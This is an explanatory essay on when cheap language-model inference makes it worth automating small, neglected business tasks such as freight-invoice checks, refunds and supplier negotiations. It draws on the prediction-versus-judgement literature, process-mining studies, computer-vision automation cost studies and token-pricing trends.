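# Cheap automated inference for business tasks too small to justify human attention

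## Inference, judgement and business processes

In 2023, Genuine Cable Group, an American company with 1,200 employees, had tens of thousands of suppliers and spent as little as $10,000 a year with some of them. A professional buyer could probably negotiate better terms on a contract of that size, such as a discount for earlier payment, but preparing and bargaining would use up much of the gain. According to *Procurement in the Age of Automation* in MIT Sloan Management Review, procurement departments usually negotiate only with their major suppliers, which make up about 20% of all suppliers and 80% of the budget, and offer the rest a non-negotiable standard contract.

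Negotiating a small contract is a neglected task, one whose result is worth something but less than the human time it would take. Firms leave many such tasks undone because people cost too much and ordinary software costs too much to build. According to one argument in the economics of AI, the technology's value comes mainly from doing these tasks with cheap runs of a trained model, and less from replacing work that people already do.

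### Processes and their costs

A business process is a repeated sequence of steps that turns a request or an event into a result. When an invoice arrives, for example, a clerk reads off the supplier and the amount, compares them with the order, assigns the cost to an account in the firm's books, gets a manager's approval and sends the payment. Each step is a piece of work whose output the next person or program can use. Steps in the same process can require very different things. Checking the amount against the order means comparing two numbers, while approval may depend on whether the manager thinks the goods were any good.

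The fixed cost of automating a step covers connecting the automation to the accounting system, writing instructions, testing, and fixing it when suppliers change their forms. It stays the same however many cases the firm has. The marginal cost is what each additional case costs once the automation exists. If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is c and the firm has n cases, the average cost per case is F/n + c, so a firm with a large F and few cases has a high average cost even when c is very low. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, said in an article from the university's Rotman School of Management that firms must spend on data and staff training before they can use AI, and that those that merely do their old work slightly better tend not to earn the money back.

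### Two meanings of "inference"

In statistics, inference means drawing a conclusion from data. For example, an analyst might study a year of refund claims and conclude that claims on shoes are more often honest than claims on phones. Engineers who build AI systems use the word to mean running a trained model on one case to get an output. A developer first trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers on a large body of examples until its outputs are good enough. Inference then happens every time somebody uses the model, and the user typically pays for each run. From here on, "inference" has only the engineers' meaning.

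"Inference" can mean running a model or drawing a conclusion, and people confuse the two because they overlap. A run that labels an email as a complaint yields a conclusion about that email, but a run can also yield a reply, a price or an instruction to pay. A language model produces all of these by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* that tools which write and draw are therefore still prediction engines, and in the technical sense they are right. But a business needs to distinguish predicted text that states a conclusion, such as "this customer is probably telling the truth", from predicted text that states a decision, such as "refund granted".

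### Prediction and judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are the economists most closely associated with the distinction between prediction and judgement, through their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* and a series of papers. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) defines prediction as using information you have to generate information you don't have. This covers the present as well as the future, so a doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is predicting. Judgement is working out what the possible results of an action are worth.

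Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's standard example, in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank does not know whether the payment is fraudulent, so it needs a prediction, which is an estimate of the chance of fraud. It also needs a judgement of how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief. If p is the chance of fraud, L the cost of approving a fraudulent payment and C the cost of refusing an honest one, the bank should refuse when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, or when p is above C/(C + L). With invented figures of $200 for L and $10 for C, the threshold is just under 5%. If the bank decides that insulted customers close their accounts, and raises C to $100, the threshold rises to 33%. The bank would refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud under the first judgement and approve it under the second.

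In the general model, a decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world and a signal s changes the odds on θ. The decision-maker uses prediction to estimate those odds and judgement to determine u. Economists and computer scientists almost always take u as given, an assumption that the economist Andrea Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, calls highly unrealistic. In his example of university admissions, a model trained on past students may predict an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university still does not know how admitting people with high grades will affect its reputation and finances over the following decades.

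The best-known claim in this work is that cheaper prediction raises the value of judgement. Agrawal and colleagues compare the two to golf clubs and golf balls, because people buy more balls when clubs get cheaper. A numerical example based on the 2019 model illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a firm's standard terms are worth 6 to it with any supplier. It could instead offer early payment for a discount, which is worth either 10 or 0, depending on whether the supplier is short of cash. A supplier is equally likely to be short of cash or not. Nobody at the firm has yet worked out in which case the offer pays, and in each case it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.

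With neither prediction nor judgement, the offer is worth 5 on average, so the firm sticks with the alternative worth 6. Prediction alone changes nothing, because learning that the supplier is short of cash does not help a firm that has not worked out what the offer would bring in that situation. With judgement alone, the firm knows where the offer pays but not which situation it is in, so it makes the offer only if it pays in both, which happens one time in four and gives an average of 7. With both, it makes the offer whenever it pays in the situation at hand, and the average is 8. Judgement therefore adds 1 without prediction and 2 with it. But if judging is so quick that the firm would think through both situations in advance anyway, further improvements in judgement are worth less to a firm with the prediction than to one without, since it has only one situation to think about.

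*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), divides judgement into two abilities. "Payoff judgment" is the ability to see which action suits a given situation, and "opportunity judgment" is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. In their model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgement. They may not raise the value of payoff judgement, because people who have a good tool put in less effort of their own, and the rate of success may drop. Opportunity judgement probably matters a good deal for neglected tasks, since a task that nobody does is not in anyone's job description.

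Prat and Goldfarb disagree about how firm the line between prediction and judgement is. Prat holds that judgement is a different kind of problem, one that no analysis of big data can solve. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb agreed that a model with enough data can learn to predict people's judgements. The 2017 article had already described a start-up that trained scheduling assistants on people's emails for this purpose. Goldfarb sees limits, because tastes change and nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, suggested that a current model may already be able to identify answers worth double-checking. Goldfarb replied that as long as a model is sometimes wrong, somebody must decide whether to act differently at 99.99% accuracy than at 99.9999%. He also conceded that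 he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

### An invoice, a refund and a supplier

A firm that receives a $340 invoice for "site visit and parts" must assign it to repairs or to equipment. The firm's accounting policy sets out what belongs where, and thousands of old invoices show how the clerks have applied it. A language model that reads the invoice and names an account is estimating what the firm's accountants would have chosen, which is almost entirely prediction. People exercise judgement when they choose which accounts to keep and decide how confident the model must be before an entry goes into the books without review. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is less for a $340 repair than for an entry that alters the tax return.

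A refund outside policy requires judgement as well as prediction. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and on day 41 a customer writes that she has been in hospital. A model can estimate whether her story is true and whether she will shop there again, but those estimates don't settle whether to refund her. Someone has to weigh the $60 refund, the value of keeping a loyal customer, and fairness to customers who were refused on day 41 after making a less persuasive case. A manager can decide this once and write a rule allowing refunds of up to $100 within 60 days of purchase when illness or bereavement prevented an earlier return. The model then predicts whether the letter describes an illness and applies the manager's judgement.

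If the instructions say only "be fair, and keep good customers", nobody at the shop has set the trade-off, and the model sets it letter by letter. How it does so depends on its training, and therefore mostly on the company that built it. Goldfarb advises firms to know which outcomes they want before they talk to a vendor, because choosing one means delegating to it their understanding of what matters. Prat's point about bank fraud, that people respond to the system that judges them, applies equally to refunds. Customers would learn which stories succeed, and the old letters would stop being a good guide to the new ones.

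In the supplier negotiations that MIT Sloan Management Review studied, at Walmart among others, people make almost all the judgements. Before the chatbot contacts anyone, managers and buyers define the trade-offs they would accept, such as a discount for earlier payment, or 60 days' written notice in place of a right to end the contract at will. The chatbot then presents the alternatives to a person at the supplier without the buyer's involvement. The outcomes are deterministic, so the firm cannot end up with terms that nobody approved. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task, could work from a much looser brief, such as "get good terms from this supplier". It would then have to decide for itself how much reliable delivery is worth compared with a 2% discount.

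Agrawal and colleagues are sceptical of full automation in general. In the 2025 paper they argue that it requires judgement fixed before the work begins, whether in code, decision rules or training data. By that definition, even the agent with the loose brief runs on judgement fixed in advance, though nobody at the firm wrote it. A fully automated system misses some openings a person would notice and mishandles some of those it finds, and these losses compound. If it catches 80% of the openings and picks the right action in 80% of those, it gets at most 64% of the value, before counting any savings in cost. They expect better tools to make full automation less attractive, because the tools also make the person using them more productive.

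This comparison assumes that a person would otherwise do the work. The alternative for a $10,000 contract is the standard form, so getting 64% of the gain from negotiation is better than getting none, provided the errors do not cost more than the gain. In *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the same point about AI in general, that being "adequate and scalable" can be enough.

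### A person, a written rule and a model

Agrawal and colleagues divide a task into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning supplies the prediction, and whoever automates the task must get the other parts from elsewhere. A person, a software rule and a model therefore need different things before they can handle their first case.

| | Needed before the first case | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Source of the judgement |
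|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Familiarity with the firm's practice, access to the files, free time | Low for a new kind of task | High: minutes or hours of pay | The person, when the case comes up |
| Written rule | Inputs in fixed fields, a list of the situations that can arise, an agreed answer for each | Often high: programmers build it and maintain it | Close to zero | Whoever wrote the rule |
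| Model | The relevant documents, instructions or examples, a link to the software that acts, some way to check outputs | Varies widely with the links and the checking | Low: the price of a run, plus any checking | The instructions where they cover the case, otherwise the training |

Rules work well when the information they need is already recorded. "Add 2% to any bill unpaid after 30 days" needs only a date and an amount, which the accounting system already holds. Rules fail on text and speech because their author has to list in advance the ways people might express the same thing. A customer with a broken zip may write that the coat "came apart", that it "won't do up" or that her son "has already broken it". A rule that searches for the word "refund" will also flag a customer who writes that she does not want one. Each fix to the rule creates new exceptions, and speech adds accents, half-finished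 sentences and misheard words.

Programmers had the same problem in other fields. The 2017 article gives the example of writing a program to recognise an apple in a basket of groceries. The programmer can describe the apple's colour and shape, but other things share them, and adding detail makes the complexity grow exponentially. Driving software built from "if then else" statements made slow progress for the same reason, and by the 1980s it was clear that AI systems made of expert-written rules could not cope with most settings outside the laboratory and the factory. Part of the trouble is that people cannot state what they know, so almost nobody could write down how they recognise a friend's face. Developers of a trained model avoid the problem by supplying examples instead of a description.

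Many business rules also exist only because looking at each case was too expensive. In UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Gans gives the example of people who, without a weather forecast, either always carry an umbrella or never do, but can decide each morning once they have a forecast. A 30-day limit on returns is partly this kind of rule. A shop that can read every customer letter for a fraction of a cent could replace some of it with case-by-case decisions, if it is prepared to say what should count in them.

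Rules are still useful. In the 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, because people have learned the best response and can program it. Machines may also handle the rarest situations, because nobody can predict them or say which response would be best, so a programmed default is as good as any other. People would handle the situations in between. At an invoice desk, software might pay the regular monthly bills and return illegible ones to the sender, while a clerk handles the disputed charges. Firms can also combine inference and rules within a single case. A model extracts the reason, date and amount from a customer's letter, and an ordinary rule, which the manager can read and change, determines whether the firm pays.

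## When a task is too small to be worth doing

If a customer pays an invoice $4 short, nobody chases the difference. The phone call would take ten minutes, and ten minutes of a clerk's time costs more than $4.

A program can still do a task that is worth too little to justify a person's time. A firm with thousands of underpaid invoices, for example, can set its accounting software to send reminders. A small task stays undone only if ordinary software is impractical too. Usually the cases are too rare to repay the cost of writing a program, or they are common but vary too much for one program to cover.

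Some tasks are not worth doing because they come up too rarely. Suppose a company rents eight shops, and each landlord sends a yearly statement of service charges. One statement in ten contains a $500 error, so checking a statement is worth $50 on average. But the clerk last read the lease a year ago and needs half a day to work through it again, which costs about $120. A clerk who checked such statements every day would know the clauses and might finish in half an hour. Writing software to check eight statements a year would not be worthwhile either.

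Transport companies differ in how they lay out bills, name surcharges and round weights, so a programmer has to write a separate check for each carrier. A firm that gets 60,000 bills from 200 carriers therefore has 200 small checking tasks, averaging 300 bills each, rather than one large one.

### What firms do instead

A firm that pays its freight bills without checking them loses whatever a check would have recovered. More often, firms use a cheap substitute for looking closely at every case. An accounts department may audit one expense claim in fifty, which catches few false claims but deters some people from making them and gives a rough idea of how common they are. Blanket terms, such as a standard supplier contract or a 30-day limit on returns, also save firms from examining each case. A manager may also use a rule of thumb, such as querying only bills above $1,000.

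Sampling leaves any errors in the other 49 claims uncorrected. Blanket terms are too generous to some people and too harsh on others, and the firm never learns who is in which group. A rule of thumb works well if most errors are in large bills, but badly if carriers mostly overcharge on small ones. Each of these substitutes already gives the firm part of the value, so a firm that compares a model with doing nothing will overestimate the gain from automation.

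### A test for one task

Let v be what a perfect result is worth on an average case, and a the share of that value the model captures. One run of the model costs c. The expected cost of review and error, k, covers the time people spend on the model's outputs and the harm from wrong ones that get through. F is the fixed cost per year and N the number of cases per year. Then:

net gain per case = a·v − c − k − F/N

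The task is worth automating if this is above zero and above what the firm gets from its current substitute. v is small when each case has little value, and N is small when cases are rare. Variety raises F if each kind of case needs its own program, and it may raise k if one model handles every kind but makes more mistakes on unusual ones.

A hypothetical company receives 60,000 small freight invoices a year. Carriers overcharge by $40 on 3% of them, so a perfect check would save an average of $1.20 per invoice. Paying a clerk to compare an invoice with the agreed rates costs $3.00. Rule-based software that handles all the carriers costs $150,000 a year, or $2.50 per invoice. Both cost more than they would save, so the company leaves the invoices unchecked and loses $72,000 a year to overcharges.

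For $0.05, a language model can read an invoice and compare it with the rates. Connecting and maintaining the model costs $15,000 a year. It catches 80% of the overcharges, so a·v is $0.96. It correctly flags 2.4% of all invoices (80% of the 3% with overcharges) and mistakenly flags another 2%. Each flagged invoice takes $6 of a clerk's time, so review costs 4.4% of $6, or about $0.26 per invoice. The fixed cost adds $0.25. The net gain is about $0.40 per invoice, or $23,800 a year.

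Suppose the clerk could instead check only invoices from carriers that have overcharged before, and that there are 6,000 of these, of which 600 are wrong.

| Approach | Overcharges recovered per year | Cost per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every invoice unchecked | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Clerk checks every invoice | $72,000 | $180,000 | −$108,000 |
| Rule-based software, if it catches everything | $72,000 | $150,000 | −$78,000 |
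| Clerk checks 6,000 suspicious invoices | $24,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Model checks every invoice, clerk reviews flags | $57,600 | $33,840 | $23,760 |

If the company already follows the clerk's rule of thumb, the model adds about $17,800 a year and not $23,800.

The break-even volume is F / (a·v − c − k), which here is $15,000 / $0.646, or about 23,000 invoices a year. A firm with 10,000 invoices would gain about $6,500 after paying for inference and review, but would lose $8,500 once the fixed cost is included. It leaves the task undone, even though it could buy the same model at the same price as the larger company.

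If the average overcharge were $13, no volume would be enough, because a·v would be $0.312 and c + k would be $0.314, so every extra invoice would add to the loss. For larger overcharges the threshold falls quickly, from about 326,000 invoices a year at $15 to 23,000 at $40. Small differences in value can therefore determine whether a task is worth automating only for a giant firm or also for a medium-sized one.

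Fixed cost is a bigger obstacle for the small firm than the price of a run. Free inference would lower the break-even volume only to about 21,600, while halving the fixed cost would lower it to 11,600. The cost of review also matters more than that of inference, since doubling it from $6 would eliminate two thirds of the gain.

In practice, the company does not know the 3% error rate, because nobody has checked the invoices. It can estimate the rate from a sample. Having a clerk check 1,000 invoices costs $3,000 and recovers about $1,200, so the sample loses money, but it shows that the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The model would gain the company about $7,400 a year at 2% and about $40,000 at 4%. In this example the model is worth using at either rate, so the sample is enough to decide. If the fixed cost were $30,000, the sample would not be enough.

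*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) formalises a similar test. It calculates the cost of AI as the system's fixed cost divided by the number of times the firm deploys it, plus the running cost, a cost that depends on how capable the system must be, and a penalty for risk. The risks of AI are unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, and those of people are mistakes, absence and staff turnover. Because each side's cost is proportional to its share of the work, the side that is cheaper after these adjustments gets the whole task, unless the two tie or the firm requires a minimum human share.

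Their model assumes that somebody has to do the task, but the main alternative to automating a neglected task is leaving it undone. In the freight example, a check costs $3.00 if a clerk does it and about $0.56 if it is automated. A firm comparing only those costs would automate the check even if carriers overcharged by an average of $5, in which case the check would bring in only $0.12.

### Time saved times frequency

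Programmers have a simpler rule for deciding what to automate. A well-known version is the xkcd chart "Is It Worth the Time?", which shows how long you can work on making a routine task more efficient before you spend more time than you save over five years, according to the transcript in explain xkcd's *1205*. Saving one minute on a daily task saves 1,825 minutes in that period, which justifies about 30 hours of work. Rickard's blog post *The Automation Frontier* expresses the rule as an inequality, in which the time saved multiplied by how often the task comes up, minus the time it takes to automate, must be above zero.

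Boing Boing (2013) suggested halving the chart's figures because many routine tasks change in less than five years and then require further work. It also pointed out that free blocks of time large enough to automate something are scarce.

The first objection also applies to the freight example. Suppose the $15,000 yearly fixed cost consists of $7,000 for upkeep and a $40,000 set-up spread over five years. If carriers change their bills and rates so much that the company has to repeat the set-up after two and a half years, the fixed cost rises to $23,000 a year. The yearly gain falls to about $15,800, and the break-even volume rises to about 35,600 invoices.

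Rickard argues that language models make tasks quicker to automate because they help programmers write, debug and test code faster. Tasks that weren't worth automating before now are, and he expects there to be many of them. The programmer uses the model to build the automation, but the result may be an ordinary program that never runs a model and so competes with cheap inference. If coding tools cut the cost of the rule-based freight software from $150,000 to below $48,000 a year, and the software caught every overcharge, it would be a better choice than the model that reads each invoice.

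The programmers' rule is flawed for neglected tasks because it measures the benefit in time saved, and a task that nobody does has no time to save. Applied literally, the rule would never justify automating the freight check, because the company spends no hours on it. The test above differs from the rule mainly in replacing time saved with the value of the result, v. This makes the test harder to apply, because a firm can time a clerk but has to estimate what an undone task would be worth.

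### The long tail of cases

The rule of time and frequency doesn't account for differences between cases of the same task. Because cases differ, somebody has to decide which ones to automate. Process mining uses the records in a firm's computer systems to reconstruct how work is actually done, which makes these differences measurable. Each case leaves a sequence of steps, such as "create order, send order, receive goods, receive invoice, pay". Analysts call each distinct sequence a variant.

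In *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining*, Wil van der Aalst sorts variants by frequency and finds that about 20% of them often account for 80% of the cases. In his example, 14,992 cases follow only 20 variants, and the four most common cover 80% of the cases. There is also a long tail of variants that occur a few times each.

He divides this curve into three parts. The most common and standard cases are worth building into the firm's main information system. The cases in the middle are fairly frequent and simple but do not justify changing that system. For these, a firm can use robotic process automation, which is software that clicks and types on the same screens a person would use. People handle the remaining cases in the tail.

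Firms had tried to automate more than the most common cases before. According to van der Aalst, many workflow systems of the 1990s failed because automation was too expensive and slow, and because the real processes were much more complicated than the models of them. Software robots are cheaper because the underlying systems stay as they are. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst writes that they make it possible to automate routine work that would normally not be cost-effective. People now make the same argument about language models, that a lower fixed cost makes some less common tasks worth automating.

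Van der Aalst considered automating the tail itself pointless. He reasoned that each kind of case is too infrequent for a system to learn how people handle it, and that the decision often depends on context the information system does not hold. General language models weaken the first reason. A model trained on a vast body of text can read a kind of letter it has not encountered before, so the firm does not need hundreds of past examples of each variant. But if a clerk learns by phone that a customer is about to go bankrupt and nobody writes it down, the model lacks that information, just as the robot did.

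Some processes have a much longer tail of rare variants than others. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) describes purchasing at a multinational maker of paints and coatings, with 251,734 order items. Keeping only the most common variants of 2018, roughly 90%, left 197,010 items that followed 136 variants. Each variant therefore covered more than 1,400 items on average, which is ample volume for robotic automation.

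In a hospital emergency department, by contrast, 1,754 patient visits followed 884 different paths, an average of about two visits per path, according to *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026). The most common path, from entry through triage and a check of vital signs to discharge, covers 4.3% of visits. The ten most common cover 21.3%, and it takes 519 to cover 80%. The paper describes the department as running "an almost per-patient process".

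Such counts depend on how finely the cases are distinguished. Van der Aalst shows a log of 14,992 cases in which no variant occurs twice. Once he removes the rare activities, a few common variants cover most of the cases. Similarly, no two freight bills are the same as sequences of characters, and a program that depends on layout must handle each of 200 carriers separately. But checking whether the total matches the agreed rate for the weight and distance is the same task for every bill. A general model can do this check without a programmer first converting every bill to a common form.

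Some of the variety in business tasks is not worth automating. Van der Aalst attributes part of it to rework, typing errors and misunderstandings, and argues that firms should not automate behaviour they would rather eliminate. If a tenth of all orders are processed twice because a form is confusing, a new form is cheaper than a model that handles the repeat processing.

The long tail also includes whole processes. *The Long Tail of Business Processes*, a set of lecture slides by Christian Janiesch, describes a medium-sized firm with 235 processes important enough for each to have an owner. Conventional process management covers only a handful at a time, less than 5%, and the rest do not get adequate attention. The scarce resource is the time of the people who would improve the processes, and that time belongs in F.

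Automating the long tail brings different gains from automating neglected tasks. People do treat every patient in that emergency department, and the tail on van der Aalst's curve is mostly work that people do by hand because software could not do it cheaply enough. Automating that work saves on what is already being done. A neglected task, such as the freight check, falls below the human threshold as well as the software threshold, so automating it adds work that no one was doing. The two overlap where people handle the odd case but skip some of the steps, for example by approving an unusual claim without reading the attachments.

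### How much existing work passes the test

Much of the above depends on the size of F, which two related studies have tried to estimate for a large part of the economy. Both studies cover computer vision, software that recognises things in images.

Earlier research on AI "exposure" measured which tasks AI could do in principle. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which of those tasks a firm would save money by automating. They searched O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that computer vision could perform. For each task, they compared five years of wages with the five-year cost of a system as accurate as the workers. They defined "minimum viable scale" as the size of deployment at which the system and the workers cost the same on average.

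One study gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their work checking ingredient quality, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save around $14,000 a year. The study assumes that engineering would cost $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. At those costs, a bakery would need about 220 bakers before the camera paid for itself, even with free data and computing.

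Across the economy, 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, and vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay. Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of that pay went to tasks that were attractive to automate. In a "bare-bones" case, where data and computing cost nothing and a small team builds the system for $165,000, plus $122,840 a year, the share rose only to 49% because the work is so scattered. Even if a system cost $1,000, it would not be worth automating some tasks that make up a small part of a low-paid job in a small firm. Each equal increase in the share requires costs to fall by the same multiple.

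The 2024 study allowed only two outcomes, a system that replaces the worker on a task or no system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, added partial automation, in which the model does part of a task and a person does the rest. If L is what the firm pays for a task, δ the share of it that consists of looking, r the share of the looking that the system takes over and κ the cost of the system, the firm pays:

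L(1 − δr) + κ

Without the system, the firm pays L, so the system is worth having when δrL exceeds κ. A more accurate system takes over more of the work, which raises r, but it also costs more, which raises κ. The firm has to choose how accurate a system to buy.

To find r, Li and colleagues measure work by the uncertainty it removes. They base this on psychological experiments, going back to the 1950s, in which people took longer to make more uncertain choices. Suppose a biologist must assign an animal to one of eight equally likely species, which takes three yes-or-no questions. If the system narrows the eight species to two, it has answered two of the questions and left one, so r is two thirds. When the system makes no more errors than a typical worker, r is 1 and the task is fully automated.

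To find κ, they trained an existing image-recognition model further on new categories, in 80 different set-ups. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, the number of example images from 13 to 1,300 per category, and the size of the model from about 7,000 to 88 million adjustable numbers. Improvement slowed as they increased the data, training and model size. For a yes-or-no question, a small training run produced a system that could take over 80% of the work. Four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times the size raised this to 91%. For a choice among 500 categories, the same increase raised the share from 35% to 75%.

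Wage savings rise linearly with the uncertainty the system removes, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should therefore improve the system until the next improvement would cost more than it saves. If that point comes before the system is as accurate as a worker, partial automation is cheapest. Otherwise, full automation is cheapest. But if the fixed cost alone exceeds the possible savings, the firm should not automate.

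Li and colleagues applied this to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the jobs and asked, among other things, how often workers make mistakes on a task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to split each task into separate visual questions, and five researchers reviewed its answers. A light truck driver's vehicle inspection, for instance, involves about 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is enough washer fluid.

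If every firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for the visual part of these tasks is worth automating, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small and the savings come from a few very large ones.

The 10.8% is less than half the 2024 figure, even though the newer model gives firms an additional option. This is probably because the newer model assumes higher costs. Li and colleagues raise the building cost to $2.14 million to reflect higher pay, and they assume 1,000 rounds of trial training before launch and six retrainings a year, compared with one in the earlier study.

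Far more visual work becomes worth automating when firms share a system. If one provider serves all the firms in a narrowly defined industry, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for 96.7% of the pay for visual work. If one system serves the whole economy, that share rises to 99.6%. This is still less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this for firms that build their own systems. With one system for the whole economy, though, full automation covers 95.8% of the pay and partial automation about 4%, because thousands of firms sharing the cost can afford the last few points of accuracy. Whether people keep a share of these tasks therefore depends largely on how widely firms can share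 systems. Complicated tasks take longest to automate. With one system per industry, airport security screeners could hand over nearly all of their visual work, which takes up 24% of their time, while zoologists, who must distinguish about 250 species, could hand over less than half of theirs.

The figures for shared systems are based on the assumption that a system built once will work for every firm with the same task. Li and colleagues regard the economy-wide case as an upper bound. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the 2024 team put the potential of shared systems at up to 88% of pay for vision tasks if providers keep their prices competitive. They also argued that customers still need costly customisation even when they can buy a general model off the shelf.

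The freight example shows how much a firm's gain depends on the cost of this customisation. Suppose five firms with 12,000 invoices each buy the same service. Each recovers about $7,750 a year after paying for inference and review, so none could cover a fixed cost of $15,000 alone. If $12,000 of that cost is common to all five and split equally, and $3,000 is each firm's own cost of connecting its accounts and rates, a firm pays $5,400 and gains about $2,350. If only $6,000 is common and $9,000 is the firm's own, it pays $10,200 and loses about $2,450.

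Both studies take their engineering costs from a single IBM project, which built a forecasting system, not a vision system. Building and maintaining such a system costs about $3.5 million over five years, or $700,000 a year. Spread over 60,000 freight invoices, the yearly cost would be more than $11 each, compared with $0.25 in the example. The figures differ because the IBM project trained a system for one task, while the example gives written instructions to a general model that can already do the task fairly well. Li and colleagues accept that off-the-shelf performance is sufficient for some tasks, but their calculation includes the cost of an engineering team for every adopter. Their firm-level estimate is probably much too low for tasks where instructions are enough.

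The estimates also leave out tasks that nobody does now. Li and colleagues count only the wages a system saves on existing work, hold the list of tasks fixed, and exclude gains from better results and new products. A quality check that no bakery carries out, however useful, is not on the list and has no wages to save.

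## What an automated decision costs

The freight example used an assumed price of $0.05 for a model to read an invoice. The real price depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on which model the firm picks. The choice of model alone can change the price a hundredfold.

### Tokens and the price of one call

Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one and averages about four characters in English. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. The input is everything the model reads for one call, including the firm's instructions, and the output is everything it writes. On most current price lists, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, partly because the model reads its input in one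 pass but runs again for each token it writes.

OpenAI gives the charge for one call as:

input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate

Cached input is text that the developer has stored from a recent call and sells again at a discount.

Suppose a shop wants to sort customers' letters into complaints, refund requests and questions. The instructions and one letter are 1,500 tokens, and the model uses 150 tokens to reply with a label and a short reason. On Anthropic's smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, the input costs 1,500 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.00015 and the output costs 150 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.000075. The total is $0.000225 per letter, or about a fortieth of a cent.

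The table compares this with larger models, including those on the list OpenAI published in September 2026. The clerk earns $30 an hour, the rate implied by the $120 half day in the lease example, so a minute of the clerk's time costs $0.50.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One classification | Classifications for a minute of clerk's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.000225 | about 2,200 |
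| Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.0045 | 111 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.018 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.0225 | 22 |

Both companies also charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs as much as 44 classifications on a small model. Haiku 5.5 is five times as expensive for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which makes it much less of a bargain for long contracts.

### The falling price of a given ability

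According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of input fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Because models also improved over those years, researchers try to measure the price of a fixed level of ability, but their estimates differ widely.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale based on public test scores. It estimates that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Leaving out six tests whose questions some models may have seen in training lowered the estimate to about 30%. Nearly all of the fall came in a few months of 2025, when developers released cheap, capable models, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

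*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a faster rate, 71% a year, using data weighted toward the most-used models. Both studies found that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so a firm usually has to switch to a newer model to pay less.

Other researchers follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test, which accounts for some models using more tokens, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the fall at a factor of 13 a year. These rates apply to a buyer who always switches to the best offer, which is probably why they are so much higher than Zhu's.

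Prices have also fallen unevenly across levels of difficulty. On a test of hard science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. A job that costs $1 today would cost a tenth of a cent after two years at the first rate and 35 cents at the second. Sorting letters and reading invoices are closer to the easy end, so firms should not expect the fastest declines there. Firms also have less need for such declines, since those calls already cost a fraction of a cent.

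### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it as output. If Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before sorting a letter, the cost would rise from $0.018 to $0.098.

Agents add much more to the cost, because they call the model again after every action and each call normally includes everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 looks up a late delivery on a carrier's website in 20 steps. The browser tool definitions take about 6,600 tokens, the task takes 1,500, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of page content. The model reads 352,000 tokens over the 20 calls. With 150 tokens of output per step, the run costs $2.94, or almost six minutes of the clerk's pay. Caching the repeated text would cut the cost to about $0.46.

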